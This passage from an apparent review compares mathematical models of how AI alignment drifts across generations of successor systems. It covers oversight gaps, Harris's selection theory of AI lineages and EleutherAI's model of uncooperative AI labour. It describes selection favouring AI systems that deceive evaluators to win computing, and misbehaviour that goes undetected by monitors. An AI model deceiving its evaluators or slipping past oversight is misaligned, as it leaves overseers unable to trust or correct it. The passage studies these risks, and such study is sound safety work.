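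In this model, D grows with the difference between the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and the share that people can afford to check. More computing power increases the first share. The second depends on human experience, which people gain partly by doing the work that AI takes over. The steady level of alignment therefore keeps falling unless people increase their oversight, practise in simulations or find cheaper ways to check results. Using AI checkers makes the drift worse in the model, which multiplies the sensitivity to drift by a penalty for shared errors. The paper doesn't estimate this penalty or any other parameter in the equation from data, so the equation can't show how low alignment would fall.

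### Selection among AI lineages

A single chain leaves out competition between AI systems to produce successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, adapts the mathematics of natural selection to this case. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, and a population with a finite number of genotypes settles into a fixed distribution. AI systems, however, might design successors that have little in common with them. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree on which no program recurs, and sees no reason to expect a fixed distribution.

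People control each program's fitness, the amount of computing they give to its descendants. A program's long-run success depends on its *lineage exponent*, the average growth factor of its line of descendants over many generations. Suppose two lineages start with equal shares and one has a growth factor 10% higher than the other's. After 50 generations, it is about 117 times as large as the other and makes up more than 99% of the total. A brilliant model would therefore eventually lose out if its successors were poor at designing further successors.

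Harris shows that, without further assumptions, average fitness can fall indefinitely. It converges to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" line of copies of itself. This convergence doesn't ensure good values, because a locked copy also preserves its faults. If people allocate computing partly on impressions, and a system can increase its share by deceiving them, selection favours both capability and deception.

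Harris suggests basing the allocation on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, but wouldn't by itself move values towards what developers intend, because two lineages could do equally well on every task and still differ greatly in their values. The theory also leaves out communication between AI systems and any adaptation to how people or other systems behave.

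### What would have to be wrong?

These models use the idea of a steady state for quite different things.

| Model | What it tracks | What settles | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff model | Distance from intended values | The average and spread of deviations | Dimensions that nobody corrects |
| Clymer and colleagues' population | Share of agents still aligned | Nothing, though the decline slows | The share itself |
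| EleutherAI | Uncooperative share of AI labour | That share | How much harm the uncooperative work does |
| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | Alignment from 0 to 1 | Alignment, if oversight and drift pressure stay constant | The gap between automation and checking |
| Harris | Lineages and their fitness | Fitness, with locking and an upper limit | Programs, and traits that fitness doesn't reward |

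Some of the claims only appear to conflict because they describe different things. Programs in Harris's tree never recur, but a count of refusals can return to 40 no matter how different the programs are, so the handoff model could still hold for that count. Likewise, the uncooperative share could stay at 25% while the values behind that work followed a random walk.

The economic model and EleutherAI's conflict over whether AI can check AI. EleutherAI's central case assumes that AI labour has the same ratio of monitoring skill to AI-building skill as human labour. The economic model assumes a severe penalty for shared blind spots. If that penalty is real, f would keep falling as AI took over the monitoring, and the uncooperative share would pass 25%. If the penalty is small, the economic model overstates the drift that follows when AI takes over the checking from people.

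The Basin of Good Deference conflicts with EleutherAI's assumption of constant leakage. Systems in the basin would get better at aligning their successors, so leakage would shrink with each generation and the uncooperative share could fall towards zero. But leakage could also jump as systems become more capable. EleutherAI considered a leakage rate of 0.9, based on its reading of the *AI 2027* scenario, and found that even a thirtyfold improvement in both monitoring and repair would leave the uncooperative share just above 10%.

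The handoff model has a stationary spread in every dimension that matters only if correction also reaches the deviations that tests miss. If it does, the ship argument and the Alignment Drift Hypothesis are both wrong on that point, at least over the number of handoffs in question. EleutherAI's model could be right either way, because it allows some misbehaviour to go undetected even when the uncooperative share is stable.
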